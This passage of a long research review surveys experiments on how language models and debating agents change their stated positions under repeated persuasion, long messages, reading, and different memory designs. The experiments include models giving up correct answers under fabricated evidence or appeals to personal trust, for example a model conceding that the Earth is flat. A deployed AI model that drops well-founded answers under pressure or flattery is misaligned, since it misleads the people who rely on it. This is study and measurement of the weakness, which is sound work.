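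The rule is more useful for showing what follows from an assumption, because a researcher can replay the same record with duplicates counted, or with one objection withdrawn, and attribute the whole difference in the computed stance to that change. This is harder in a new debate, where a different stance also changes the agent's replies and the opponent's arguments. The simulation can still be biased even if the formula is neutral, because the language models' own leanings affect the extraction, the strength scores and the wording.

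A researcher could also use the engine as a baseline by giving an unaided model the same arguments and comparing its stance with the engine's computed stance after each message. If the model's stance changed at the fifth repetition but the engine's did not, the record would show that the engine had found no new argument. The researcher would then have to read the message, because the model might have responded to something new that the similarity score missed.

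## Experiments on one model under repeated persuasion

To study how a language model responds to repetition when no rule like the Belief Engine's is imposed on it, researchers argue with one model at a time and question it after each attempt. In an early experiment of this kind, Xu and colleagues (*The Earth is flat because...*, 2024) used repeated appeals to get models to endorse false claims, including the one in the title. Huang, Kwak and An (*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, 2026) rebuilt the procedure and ran it on six models.

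### Four messages against a correct answer

Huang, Kwak and An used 1,236 yes-or-no questions: 420 on general knowledge, 368 on medical research, and 448 on whether a text is hateful. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95 per cent confidence, so that a change of answer would be less likely to reflect an ambiguous question. Each conversation had three stages:

1. The model answers the question before any persuasion.
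2. A persuader sends up to four messages in favour of the wrong answer. After each one, the software asks for a bare yes or no and compares the probabilities of the two words. It then removes this exchange from the conversation.
3. The software asks the original question once more, with no new persuasive text.

The persuader uses one kind of appeal per conversation. For *repetition*, it makes the false claim four times in the same words. The other three kinds appeal to facts, to a trustworthy source or to emotion. For each of these, the persuader makes the claim once and then sends three different passages. GPT-4o wrote the passages and was allowed to make up evidence. To argue that identical twins can have different sexes, it described a rare mutation, cited an institute that had supposedly documented such cases, and invited the reader to imagine holding a twin boy and girl.

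The table shows how often each model kept the right answer through all four messages, averaged over the four kinds of appeal.

| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hateful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
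| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

On average, the smaller Qwen model resisted persuasion more often than the larger one. Huang, Kwak and An suggest that larger models may have become more agreeable through more extensive alignment training. The result is weak evidence about size in general, because most of the gap comes from the hateful texts, where the right answer is partly a matter of judgement, and the larger model did slightly better on general knowledge.

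When Llama 3.2 3B gave in, it did so at the first message 82.5 per cent of the time. It is harder to tell how quickly the other models gave in, because the study's average turn of change for each model also depends on how often it gave in. The averages must include conversations in which nothing changed, which the researchers code as 6, since the average for GPT-4o mini on hateful texts is 5.3 and only four messages contained any persuasion.

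Yes-or-no answers can also miss a gradual loss of confidence. In a second set of conversations, the models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 5. When an answer eventually changed, the rating had started at about 4.2 and fallen with each message until the switch. When the initial rating was 3 or less, it often fell nearly to 0 by the second message. Earlier messages may therefore contribute to a change that appears to result only from the latest one.

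Asking the models to rate their confidence also affected the results. They gave in more often in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, whereas people who repeatedly express an attitude tend to hold it more firmly. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on hateful texts fell from 61 to 5 per cent, while Mistral 7B's score on general knowledge rose by 36 points. Huang, Kwak and An suggest that stating confidence may bring out hidden uncertainty, or that the extra task may interfere with the answer. Because the effect differs so much between models, researchers who add a confidence question to a stance probe cannot assume that the answers will stay comparable.

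The persuader's tactics also had opposite effects on different models. A system instruction that gave GPT-4o mini low self-esteem lowered its score by 19 points on average. Attributing the messages to someone in authority made Mistral 7B more resistant, raising its score on general knowledge from 9 to 27 per cent. Polite rewording did the same for Llama 3.2 3B, raising its score from 4 to 24 per cent. The effects were not additive either. Combining the most effective tactics lowered GPT-4o mini's score on general knowledge below its score under any single tactic, but Mistral 7B resisted the combination far better than the strongest tactic alone.

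A high score on this test is not always a good sign. Every persuader argued for a false answer, so a model that ignored all messages would score 100 per cent. A low score is not always irrational either, because a reader who cannot check whether an institute really documented those twins has some reason to become less sure. A bare claim gives no further reason after the first time, but the scores in the table average repetition together with the other appeals. (Training changes them too, by very different amounts in different models.)

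None of the six was a leading model, but a more recent one has also abandoned a correct position under persuasion. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 first resists the claim that the Earth is flat, then accepts it after the user makes the exchange a matter of personal trust. "There is nothing left to hide behind," the model writes. "Just you and me." The paper calls a belief central to the extent that other beliefs depend on it, and the Earth's shape qualifies because navigation, time zones and astronomy depend on it. By that standard, the model's statement is poor evidence of a revised belief, because it doesn't show whether the dependent beliefs changed too. Asking the model next why it is night in Tokyo when it is noon in New York would be a better test.

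### Repetition without argument

Researchers have borrowed an experiment from psychology to isolate the effect of repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. They may also rate familiar things as more likeable or more important, which is the *mere exposure effect*. Truth ratings alone cannot distinguish these effects.

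In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) compared a version of GPT-3 with 1,000 people. Each person or simulated person rated 32 statements and then a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first. Earlier exposure raised the truth rating of a middling statement by 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, on a scale from 1 to 6. Ratings of interest, sentiment and importance did not rise. Truth ratings also stayed the same if the statement had been rated for truth the first time. This is unsurprising for GPT-3, because the second prompt listed the earlier ratings and the model could repeat them.

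Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, moved the experiment to a simulated social network and tested four newer models. The model plays a user scrolling through a news feed and sees five feeds of four posts each. One statement appears in every feed, and the other 15 posts appear once. The model can comment on each post, share it or ignore it. In the same conversation, it then rates the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers used 100 statements and ten sets of surrounding posts, and collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher the models rated a statement after seeing it five times than when it was new.

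| Rating | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, so Bouleimen and colleagues classify its response as an illusory truth effect. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, which looks more like a mere exposure effect. Llama rated repeated statements as slightly truer but less important, interesting and cheerful. GPT-5-nano rated repeated statements as less interesting, and its small drop in truth ratings was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

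In the three models whose truth ratings rose, implausible statements gained the most. For Gemma, the researchers' fitted line puts the gain at

$$0.868-0.365\,(r-4)$$

where *r* is the truth rating of the statement when new. A statement rated 2 gains 1.6 points, while one rated 6 gains only 0.14. The top of the scale leaves less room for a rise, but the estimates barely changed when the researchers left out the statements with the highest ratings. For anyone hoping that a model's knowledge will protect it from repetition, this is the wrong pattern, since the claims that the model had most reason to doubt moved furthest.

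The comparison is between five exposures and none, so it does not show how much each exposure after the first adds. The models' own replies may also have influenced their ratings. A model that has shared a post several times with approving comments might rate it as true because that is consistent with its earlier comments. The surrounding posts and the choice of statement each accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, while repetition, model and type of rating together accounted for 6 per cent.

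Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate. This does not necessarily contradict GPT-5-nano's result, because the models are different and an opponent in a debate supplies arguments. A model that discounts bare repetition but responds to arguments would produce both results, although neither study shows that the arguments were good.

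### Long messages and visible reasoning

Repetition can also occur within a single message. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) had models persuade one another about multiple-choice questions and contested claims. Some of the persuaders were *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Among listeners that started with the correct answer, adding this chain of thought to the persuader's message raised the rate of switching to the persuader's wrong answer by an average of 21 percentage points.

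To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with padding, random tokens or the repeated conclusion, each as long as the reasoning it replaced.

| Text attached to the persuader's message | Listeners persuaded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

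Attaching random tokens to a message produced most of the gain in persuasiveness that attaching real reasoning did, and repeating the conclusion produced a larger gain than either. The Belief Engine's filter would have counted that repeated conclusion only once. Attaching another model's reasoning made the message less persuasive than attaching none, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to flawed or contradictory reasoning. The listeners apparently responded to clashes between the attached text and the message, but the text did not have to contain an argument to make the message more persuasive.

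Qwen 2.5 7B's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token influences the next, also suggests that the model responds more to a persuader's conclusion than to the explanation. In the last layer, each token of the conclusion received about 20 times as much attention as each token of the explanation. Hiding the conclusion's key words also stopped the persuasion, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this second result is weak evidence, because hiding those words may also hide which answer the persuader recommends.

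Reasoning also helps the listener resist persuasion. Models with a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off adopted wrong answers less often when they used it before replying. The rate fell by 3.4 points when the persuader kept its reasoning private and by 10.4 points when the persuader showed it. Asking ordinary models to think step by step had a similar but smaller effect. All these listeners began with the right answer, so resisting was always correct. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a reasoning model that starts with a wrong answer is also harder to correct.

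Two features of the design limit how far the percentages generalize. The correct answer was always option A and the persuader's answer was always option D. Swapping them changed the rates but preserved the pattern between models. Most conversations also included only one attempt at persuasion, so the benefit of a long message might shrink or grow by the fifth attempt.

### Commitment to an earlier answer

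A model's first answer affects how it treats later advice. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examines why models can seem both stubborn and too easily swayed. The study measured models' confidence without leaving them any memory of their initial judgement, which is impossible with people. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview showed a *choice-supportive bias*, meaning that choosing an answer made them more confident in it and less willing to change it. They also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that agreed with it. The paper reports that this differs qualitatively from Bayesian updating.

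An agent's commitment to its first answer and its overreaction to opposing messages can hide each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voting agent starts out 80 per cent confident, or at odds of 4 to 1, and that each opposing message should halve its odds. After one message, it should be at 2 to 1. A second agent has the same evidence, but its commitment to its first answer doubles its starting odds to 8 to 1, and it divides them by four at each opposing message. After one message, it is also at 2 to 1, so its confidence at that point reveals neither bias.

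| Opposing messages | Bayesian agent | Agent with both biases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 89% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% |

The second agent looks overconfident before any challenge and too easily persuaded after three. After one challenge the agents agree exactly, so an experiment with a single challenge would not reveal either problem. If real models behave like this, making them less confident at the start would make the later overreaction worse.

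An earlier result from Ni and Zou fits the first bias. When they hid a small Qwen model's own previous answer from it, the model conformed to its peers far more often. Commitment may therefore help a model keep a correct answer, but it could equally help it keep a wrong one, including one it has just adopted from a persuader. Commitment also makes experiments harder to compare. Huang, Kwak and An removed every yes-or-no answer from the conversation, so their models could not see the answers they had already given. The same models might resist persuasion for longer in an ordinary chat.

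### Changes that persist or fade

Most of these experiments measure a stance immediately after the persuasion. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) also measured it later. They asked a model to choose between two sides of a contested claim, showed it a persuasive message or control text, and asked again. After eight unrelated questions and answers, they asked a third time. They used 56 pairs of claims with no objectively correct answer and three fairly small models. A change *persisted* if the model still gave its new answer the third time, and *faded* if it had gone back to its original answer.

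The table compares the control condition with two of the five tactics they tested, an endorsement by an authority and an argument from evidence.

| Model and condition | Persisted | Faded | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, no persuasion | 51.5% | 28.6% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, authority | 69.4% | 20.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, evidence | 68.4% | 20.9% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, no persuasion | 32.7% | 5.6% | 61.7% |
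| Mistral Nemo 12B, authority | 43.9% | 6.6% | 49.5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, evidence | 45.9% | 3.1% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no persuasion | 86.7% | 0.5% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, authority | 75.0% | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, evidence | 80.6% | 0.0% | 19.4% |

Llama changed its answer most often when nobody tried to persuade it, and all five tactics reduced the number of lasting changes. Without persuasion, it changed 87 per cent of its answers at the second question. A model that picked one of the two sides at random each time would change about half, so something in the procedure must have made Llama switch sides, perhaps the control text or simply being asked again.

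The other two models have the same problem to a lesser extent. GPT-4.1 nano kept a changed answer in 69 per cent of trials after an appeal to authority, but also in 52 per cent with no persuasion. By subtraction, persuasion accounts for about 18 points, and roughly three quarters of the lasting changes would have happened anyway. For Mistral Nemo, the most effective tactic added 13 points. Any experiment without such a control, including the one by Huang, Kwak and An, may overstate the effect of persuasion by counting changes that would have happened without it.

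How often changes lasted depended more on the model than on the tactic. After an appeal to authority, 77 per cent of GPT-4.1 nano's changes lasted through the unrelated exchanges, compared with 87 per cent of Mistral Nemo's and 99 per cent of Llama's. Llama's changes lasted equally well without persuasion, so their persistence is not evidence that an argument had convinced it. If its most recent answer was still in its context, Llama may have been repeating that answer, which would be consistent with the choice-supportive bias.

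Jeong and colleagues also tested whether persuasion affects later work on an unrelated task. An agent first discussed a claim on a subject such as climate engineering or online privacy, and had to commit to the opposing view in its own words. It then wrote code or researched a topic on the web. Agents that had read a persuasive argument spent 56 per cent longer on web research than agents that had read neutral text in a conversation of the same length.

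| Previous conversation | Time on web research | Websites visited | Time on coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 seconds | 2.5 | 21 seconds |
| Neutral | 61 seconds | 2.1 | 51 seconds |
| Persuasive | 96 seconds | 2.4 | 25 seconds |

The agents with no previous conversation behaved much more like the agents that had faced persuasion than like those in the neutral group. The neutral conversation, rather than the persuasion, may therefore have changed the agents' behaviour. Web activity also increased whether or not the persuasion had worked, and the combinations of persona and tactic with the most lasting changes of stance did not reliably show larger changes in behaviour. These results suggest that the preceding text affected the agents' later work, but they show no clear role for the stance itself.

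The result was clearer when the researchers directly stated the agent's belief about an unrelated claim just before the task. The agent made 3.2 web searches on average when they stated that it believed the claim, compared with 4.4 when they stated that it disbelieved the claim and 4.3 after a neutral statement. The agent was following a description of itself, though, and had not been through any persuasion.

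### Debate compared with reading

A model's stance can also change when nobody is arguing with it. Besides the debates described earlier, Geng and colleagues tested three other ways of filling a context window. In *one-sided persuasion*, one model tries for ten rounds to persuade another with a single technique, such as supplying information or appealing to empathy. In *reading*, the model receives up to 80,000 words of political writing. In *research*, it searches the web for material on a political topic and writes a report. The table gives the share of stated positions that changed, then the share of choices that changed in the later tasks.

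| Model | Debate | Persuasion by information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |

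Arguing seems to change models' positions much more than reading does, but the two were tested on different questions. The debates and persuasion concerned moral dilemmas and safety queries, many chosen because models from different companies disagree about them. After reading and research, the models answered 51 survey questions on political topics such as gun control and single-use plastics. Some of the difference may come from how firmly the models held their initial positions on each set of questions.

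The reading and research tests used the same questions, and reading changed more stated positions in every model. The research agents mostly collected short excerpts and summaries, partly because of copyright restrictions, while the readers had the long texts themselves. GPT-5's stated positions changed in only 1.7 per cent of cases after research, so at least on these questions, it rarely changed its answer just because it was asked again.

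Its choices were less steady. They changed about as often after research as after reading, and the same was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro (24 and 26 per cent) and Grok 4 (25 and 23 per cent). If reading moves a model's political views more than research does, and the choices reflect those views, the choices should have changed more after reading. Many of these changes may be ordinary variation from one run to the next. A control in which the model repeats the tasks with nothing in between would show whether they are.

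Geng and colleagues varied the length of one-sided persuasion conversations with GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet from two to ten rounds. Most changes in stated positions appeared early, while changes in choices continued to accumulate, so an experiment that ended when stated positions levelled off would have missed some of the changes in choices. GPT-5 changed between 61 and 73 per cent of its stated positions, depending on the persuasion technique, but the technique had no detectable effect on either model's choices.

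Reading a political text shifted the models' stated positions towards the politics of that text. Conservative texts had more effect than progressive ones, probably because the models' initial answers were mostly progressive and had more room to move in the other direction. Longer conservative passages generally produced more change, while progressive texts produced change either early or not at all.

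Geng and colleagues then tested which parts of a text changed a model's answers by hiding the sentences most closely related to each survey question, or by showing the model only those sentences. After reading complete conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers on a smaller set of ten questions. It still changed 90 per cent with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden, and 77 per cent after reading only the ten most relevant. The researchers conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information. Grok's results also fit a simpler explanation. A political book repeats its case many times, much like someone making the same objection five times in different words, so either a small part of the book or the remainder is enough to change the model's answers.

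### Fading, deletion and storage

Geng and colleagues measured stances immediately after the reading or debate, and they list how long the changes last as an open question. That depends on what happens to the text that caused the changes.

In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, the persuasive message stayed in the conversation while unrelated exchanges accumulated after it. Some stances faded even though the conversation contained no new argument for the original side. In Akbar and colleagues' belief layer, by contrast, eight questions about other subjects would leave a belief unchanged. To reproduce GPT-4.1 nano's behaviour, a simulator would need a second kind of forgetting that depends on how many turns have passed.

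Deleting the conversation removes any effect of earlier exposure on an agent with fixed weights and no saved notes, because nothing else carries the exposure forward. Griffin and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could not show such an effect if the two rating tasks were in separate prompts.

Partial deletion is harder to predict. Software often trims or summarises a long conversation to fit the context window, and it may remove the arguments but keep the agent's concession. Choice-supportive bias suggests that the agent would then defend the concession as its own answer, so the stance could become more persistent after the arguments for it were removed.

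Jeong and colleagues left long-running agents and long-term manipulation of context to future work, so their percentages do not indicate how long a stance saved in external memory would last. An experimenter could separate the possibilities by giving the voting agent five hostile messages and then repeating the stance probe under four conditions:

- *The conversation continues on other subjects.* A return to the original stance would be fading within the context.
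- *The software deletes the opponent's messages but keeps the agent's replies.* A change that survives depends on the agent's own earlier words.
- *The agent starts a new conversation with no saved notes.* The stance should return to the model prior, apart from random variation.
- *The agent starts a new conversation with its notes.* Any difference from the previous condition comes from memory.

Because Llama often changed sides by itself, each condition would also need a matching run without a persuader. In the last condition, the result would depend on what the note contained. If it recorded only that compulsory voting goes too far, the agent would know its stance but not the reasons for it, so it could not reconsider them. The agent could still recognise that it had heard only one objection if the note recorded that an opponent had objected five times that reluctant voters tick boxes at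 random.

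## Experiments on what debating agents remember

When an agent's external memory holds more notes than fit in its context window, the software selects which ones to include, and this determines which arguments the agent can consider. Several experiments have varied what agents retain from one round to the next and measured the effect on their positions or answers.

### How an agent retrieves a memory

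An early and influential design comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes 25 simulated residents of a small town, all run on GPT-3.5. Each agent keeps a *memory stream*, a list of short descriptions of events. Before the agent speaks or acts, the software gives every entry a score, which is the sum of three numbers:

- *Recency* starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 per cent for each simulated hour since the software last retrieved the entry.
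- *Importance* is a rating from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up), which the language model assigns when the software saves the entry.
- *Relevance* is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the entry and of the agent's current situation.

The software rescales each number to between 0 and 1 across the whole stream, adds the three to score each entry, and fills the context with the highest-scoring entries. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this score.

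Suppose the voting agent once read a large study showing that reluctant voters choose as carefully as anyone else, and the model rated the study's importance at 9. Over the past five hours, an opponent has said five times that reluctant voters tick boxes at random, and the model rated each statement's importance at 5. The study and the opponent's statements are equally relevant to the debate. The stream is long and varied enough that rescaling leaves recency unchanged and turns an importance rating *r* into (*r* − 1)/9.

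| Entry | Last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 day ago | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 2.68 |
| Study | 7 days ago | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 2.22 |
| Study | 30 days ago | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| Opponent's claim, oldest copy | 5 hours ago | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 2.32 |

If the context has room for five entries, the study drops out after a little over five days. Copies of the opponent's claim then fill all five places, because the score has no penalty for duplicates. Retrieval also resets an entry's recency, so the claim stays near the top while the study keeps falling in rank. The study has its full effect until it disappears from the context, whereas an old comment in Akbar and colleagues' belief layer loses influence gradually.

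The study is still in storage, and a more specific query can retrieve it. If someone asks about research on reluctant voters, the study's relevance might rise to 1 and the claim's might fall to 0.4. Even after 30 days, the study would then score higher than the claim, at 1.92 to 1.82.

Rescaling makes the order of arguments matter in short debates too. Recency falls only from 1 to 0.95 over ten hours, but if the stream contains nothing older, rescaling stretches that drop to run from 1 to 0. The opening argument then loses a full point, which equals the gap in rescaled importance between the most and least important entries in the stream.

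The town's agents also write *reflections*, general conclusions that the model draws from recent entries two or three times per simulated day. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, an agent called Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research, if he had reflections to draw on, but otherwise chose the neighbour he met most often, though only in passing. Reflection can therefore keep an agent from treating what it encounters most often as most important.

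*User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (2023) describes a simulator that strengthens an agent's observations when similar ones recur and turns them into long-term memories. This rule imitates human memory, which suits a simulation of people. But it is the reverse of novelty weighting, because a persuader can make an agent remember a claim for longer just by repeating it.

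### Memory of past opinions

Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how seeing their own earlier opinions affects agents. Eighteen agents discussed whether a project should receive full, partial or no funding. In each of 90 rounds, two randomly chosen agents read each other's opinions and stated new ones. The table below covers runs in which 16 of the 18 agents (89 per cent) began in favour of full funding, and shows the percentage who favoured it at the end.

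| Project | Llama 3 70B, no memory | Llama 3 70B, memory | Mistral 7B, no memory | Mistral 7B, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thing A" | 6.7 | 28.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Affordable housing | 14.4 | 40.8 | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| Destructive bombs | 2.2 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

With memory, groups of Llama 3 agents stayed closer to their starting opinions, although most agents still moved and the results varied widely between runs. Mistral's support for full funding hardly changed. Memory also made little difference to Llama 3 when the agents began evenly divided over "Thing A", with 97 per cent of agents favouring partial funding at the end without memory and 94 per cent with it.

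The discussions of "Thing A" contained no evidence, since even the reasons were placeholders such as "REASON A". Agents changed their opinions largely because they tended to seek a midpoint with whoever they met. Memory helped them resist that tendency, which seems sensible, but it also preserved support for the bombs. The share of Llama 3 agents who wanted to give the bombs at least some money rose from 17 to 32 per cent. None of the questions had a correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether agents with memory would also have resisted a good argument.

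*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of storing a discussion. With *cumulative memory*, the software adds every message the agent writes or reads to a list. With *reflective memory*, the agent keeps a summary and revises it after each exchange. Ten GPT-3.5 agents with different personas discussed 15 claims known to be true or false, such as the claim that global warming is a conspiracy. In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a short post and another reacted to it. A classifier scored each reaction from −2 to 2.

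The table shows the standard deviation of the agents' final opinions, compared with 1.49 at the start. The researchers wrote a true and a false version of each claim, and told some agents to favour information that supported their beliefs (weak confirmation bias) or to dismiss all other information (strong confirmation bias).

| Claim and instruction | Cumulative | Reflective |
|---|---|---|
| False, no bias | 0.60 | 0.75 |
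| False, weak bias | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| False, strong bias | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| True, no bias | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| True, weak bias | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| True, strong bias | 1.52 | 1.65 |

Opinions stayed further apart with reflective memory in all six conditions, though the result for false claims with weak bias is doubtful. The study gives an overall figure of 1.04 for reflective memory in that condition, but its separate figures for science, history and common sense average 0.86, which would erase the difference. The instruction to be biased generally had a larger effect than the type of memory.

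Wider disagreement did not indicate better judgement. Without a bias instruction, groups with either type of memory rejected false claims about equally, with average final opinions of −1.33 and −1.37. A summary may preserve disagreement by dropping other agents' arguments or by keeping the agent's own position prominent, but the spread of opinions is not enough to tell which.

### Masking suspected errors

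More recent experiments use questions with known answers and test ways to improve what agents read. In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* by Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), "memory" means the answers from the previous round of debate. Before each new round, the software hides the answers that look wrong. In one version, the model judges each answer as right, wrong or uncertain. The other version keeps only the answer with the lowest *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model.

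Tian and colleagues justify masking with a simple model. If an agent reads $N_e$ wrong answers, they assume that it answers correctly in the next round with probability

$$e^{-\alpha N_e}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that is larger for agents that errors mislead more easily. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the probability is 100 per cent after no wrong answers, 61 per cent after one and 37 per cent after two. Masking an error always helps under this assumption. Masking a correct answer costs nothing, because the formula doesn't count correct answers. Taken literally, it even implies that an agent whose mask hides everything will always be right. In practice, the value of a mask depends on how well it separates errors from correct answers, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

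Tian and colleagues ran two-round debates among three agents. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, for these debates and for a vote among six separate attempts without debate.

| Model | Plain debate | Mask by judgement | Mask by perplexity | Vote only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 96.4% |
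| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 81.2% | 80.8% | 82.2% | 88.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 97.4% |

On harder mathematics, the perplexity mask raised Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy in debate by 9 points to 80.2 per cent, slightly below the 82.0 per cent achieved by a plain vote. The same mask lowered QwQ's accuracy from 79.2 to 75.0 per cent. In most cases, masking used about 30 per cent fewer tokens than plain debate.

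In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-tested masking while developing a rival method. With the perplexity mask, average accuracy over four tests was 4 to 7 points lower than with plain debate for all three models. Accuracy fell most on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where Gemma 3 4B dropped from 69 to 45 per cent. This is a plausible weakness of perplexity masking, because a misconception that appears often in training text may have low perplexity.

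A different risk of masking replies based on the model's own judgement is that a model already leaning towards a wrong answer may hide the one correct reply that could have changed its answer. Singer and colleagues' coherence-minded agents polarised in a similar way, although they weighed each reason before forgetting it.

### Retrieving lessons from past debates

Jin and colleagues give each agent a memory bank of earlier debates on other questions, with a record of who turned out to be right. At each new round, the software selects cases according to the state of the current debate. It first finds the past situations most similar to the present one, then chooses among them one at a time by the highest value of

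$$\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(e,s)\,r(e)-(1-\lambda)\max_{e'}\mathrm{sim}(e,e'),\qquad \lambda=1-0.9\,C$$

The first similarity compares case *e* with the current situation *s*, and the second compares it with the cases already chosen, *e′*. The number *r* is 1 if the agent ended that past debate with a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *C* is the share of agents that currently give the most popular answer. When agents disagree, $\lambda$ is high and the software gives more weight to relevant cases that the agent ended with a correct answer. As agents converge, it gives more weight to variety, so cases in which a majority was wrong are more likely to be selected.

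Suppose one candidate is a success with a similarity of 0.9 to both the current debate and a case already chosen, and another is a failure with a similarity of 0.2 to the chosen case. If three agents all give different answers, $\lambda$ is 0.7 and the success scores higher, at 0.36 compared with −0.06 for the failure. If two of them agree, $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the failure scores higher, at −0.12 compared with −0.18 for the success.

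The rule serves its purpose only indirectly, because multiplying by *r* gives a failure no credit for relevance. Within the initial shortlist, a failure can be selected only for being unlike the cases already chosen. In the experiments, a debate also ended as soon as all three agents agreed, so the agents never saw a past failure that might have challenged a unanimous mistake.

The software also uses the retrieved cases to estimate how reliable each agent has been in similar situations. It then labels the agent's current answer as high or low confidence, or leaves it unlabelled. The table shows average accuracy over four tests of mathematics, economics, engineering and common misconceptions.

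| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 57.1% | 77.1% | 48.4% |
| Retrieved cases and confidence labels | 60.7% | 78.0% | 50.5% |
| Retrieved cases only | 58.5% | 76.8% | 49.0% |
| Confidence labels only | 57.6% | 78.2% | 48.4% |
| Vote among nine attempts, no debate | 59.3% | 70.6% | 47.6% |

(For Gemma with retrieved cases only, the study prints an average of 47.9, but its four scores average 49.0.)

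The full method beat plain debate on every model, though by less than one point on Qwen3. Removing the retrieved cases from Qwen3's prompt did not lower its accuracy. But the software still used the memory bank to compute the labels in that condition, so the bank may still have been useful.

Adjusting $\lambda$ to the state of the debate also added little. Across two models and two tests, it averaged 66.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.7 for the best fixed $\lambda$ and 63.5 for random cases. The tests had 211 and 166 questions, so the advantage over the best fixed $\lambda$ was about one question per test.

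Jin and colleagues also counted how often agents changed their answers on questions that most agents initially got wrong. They compared the full method with the version without confidence labels. Both versions retrieved cases, so the differences measure the effect of the labels. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5.

| Test | Correct to wrong, no labels | Correct to wrong, labels | Wrong to correct, no labels | Wrong to correct, labels |
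|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.4% | 22.2% | 9.5% | 12.7% |
| Economics | 14.8% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 17.2% |
| Engineering | 41.0% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 16.4% |
| Misconceptions | 26.9% | 20.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |

Agents with labels kept correct answers more often and corrected more wrong ones on mathematics and misconceptions. This is encouraging, because agents that had simply become more stubborn would have corrected fewer wrong answers. But the improvement came from past records of who was right, which require some way of checking each earlier answer. No such record exists for a question like whether voting should be compulsory. Jin and colleagues also warn that a memory bank full of systematic mistakes could reinforce a wrong consensus.

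### Keeping contradictory records

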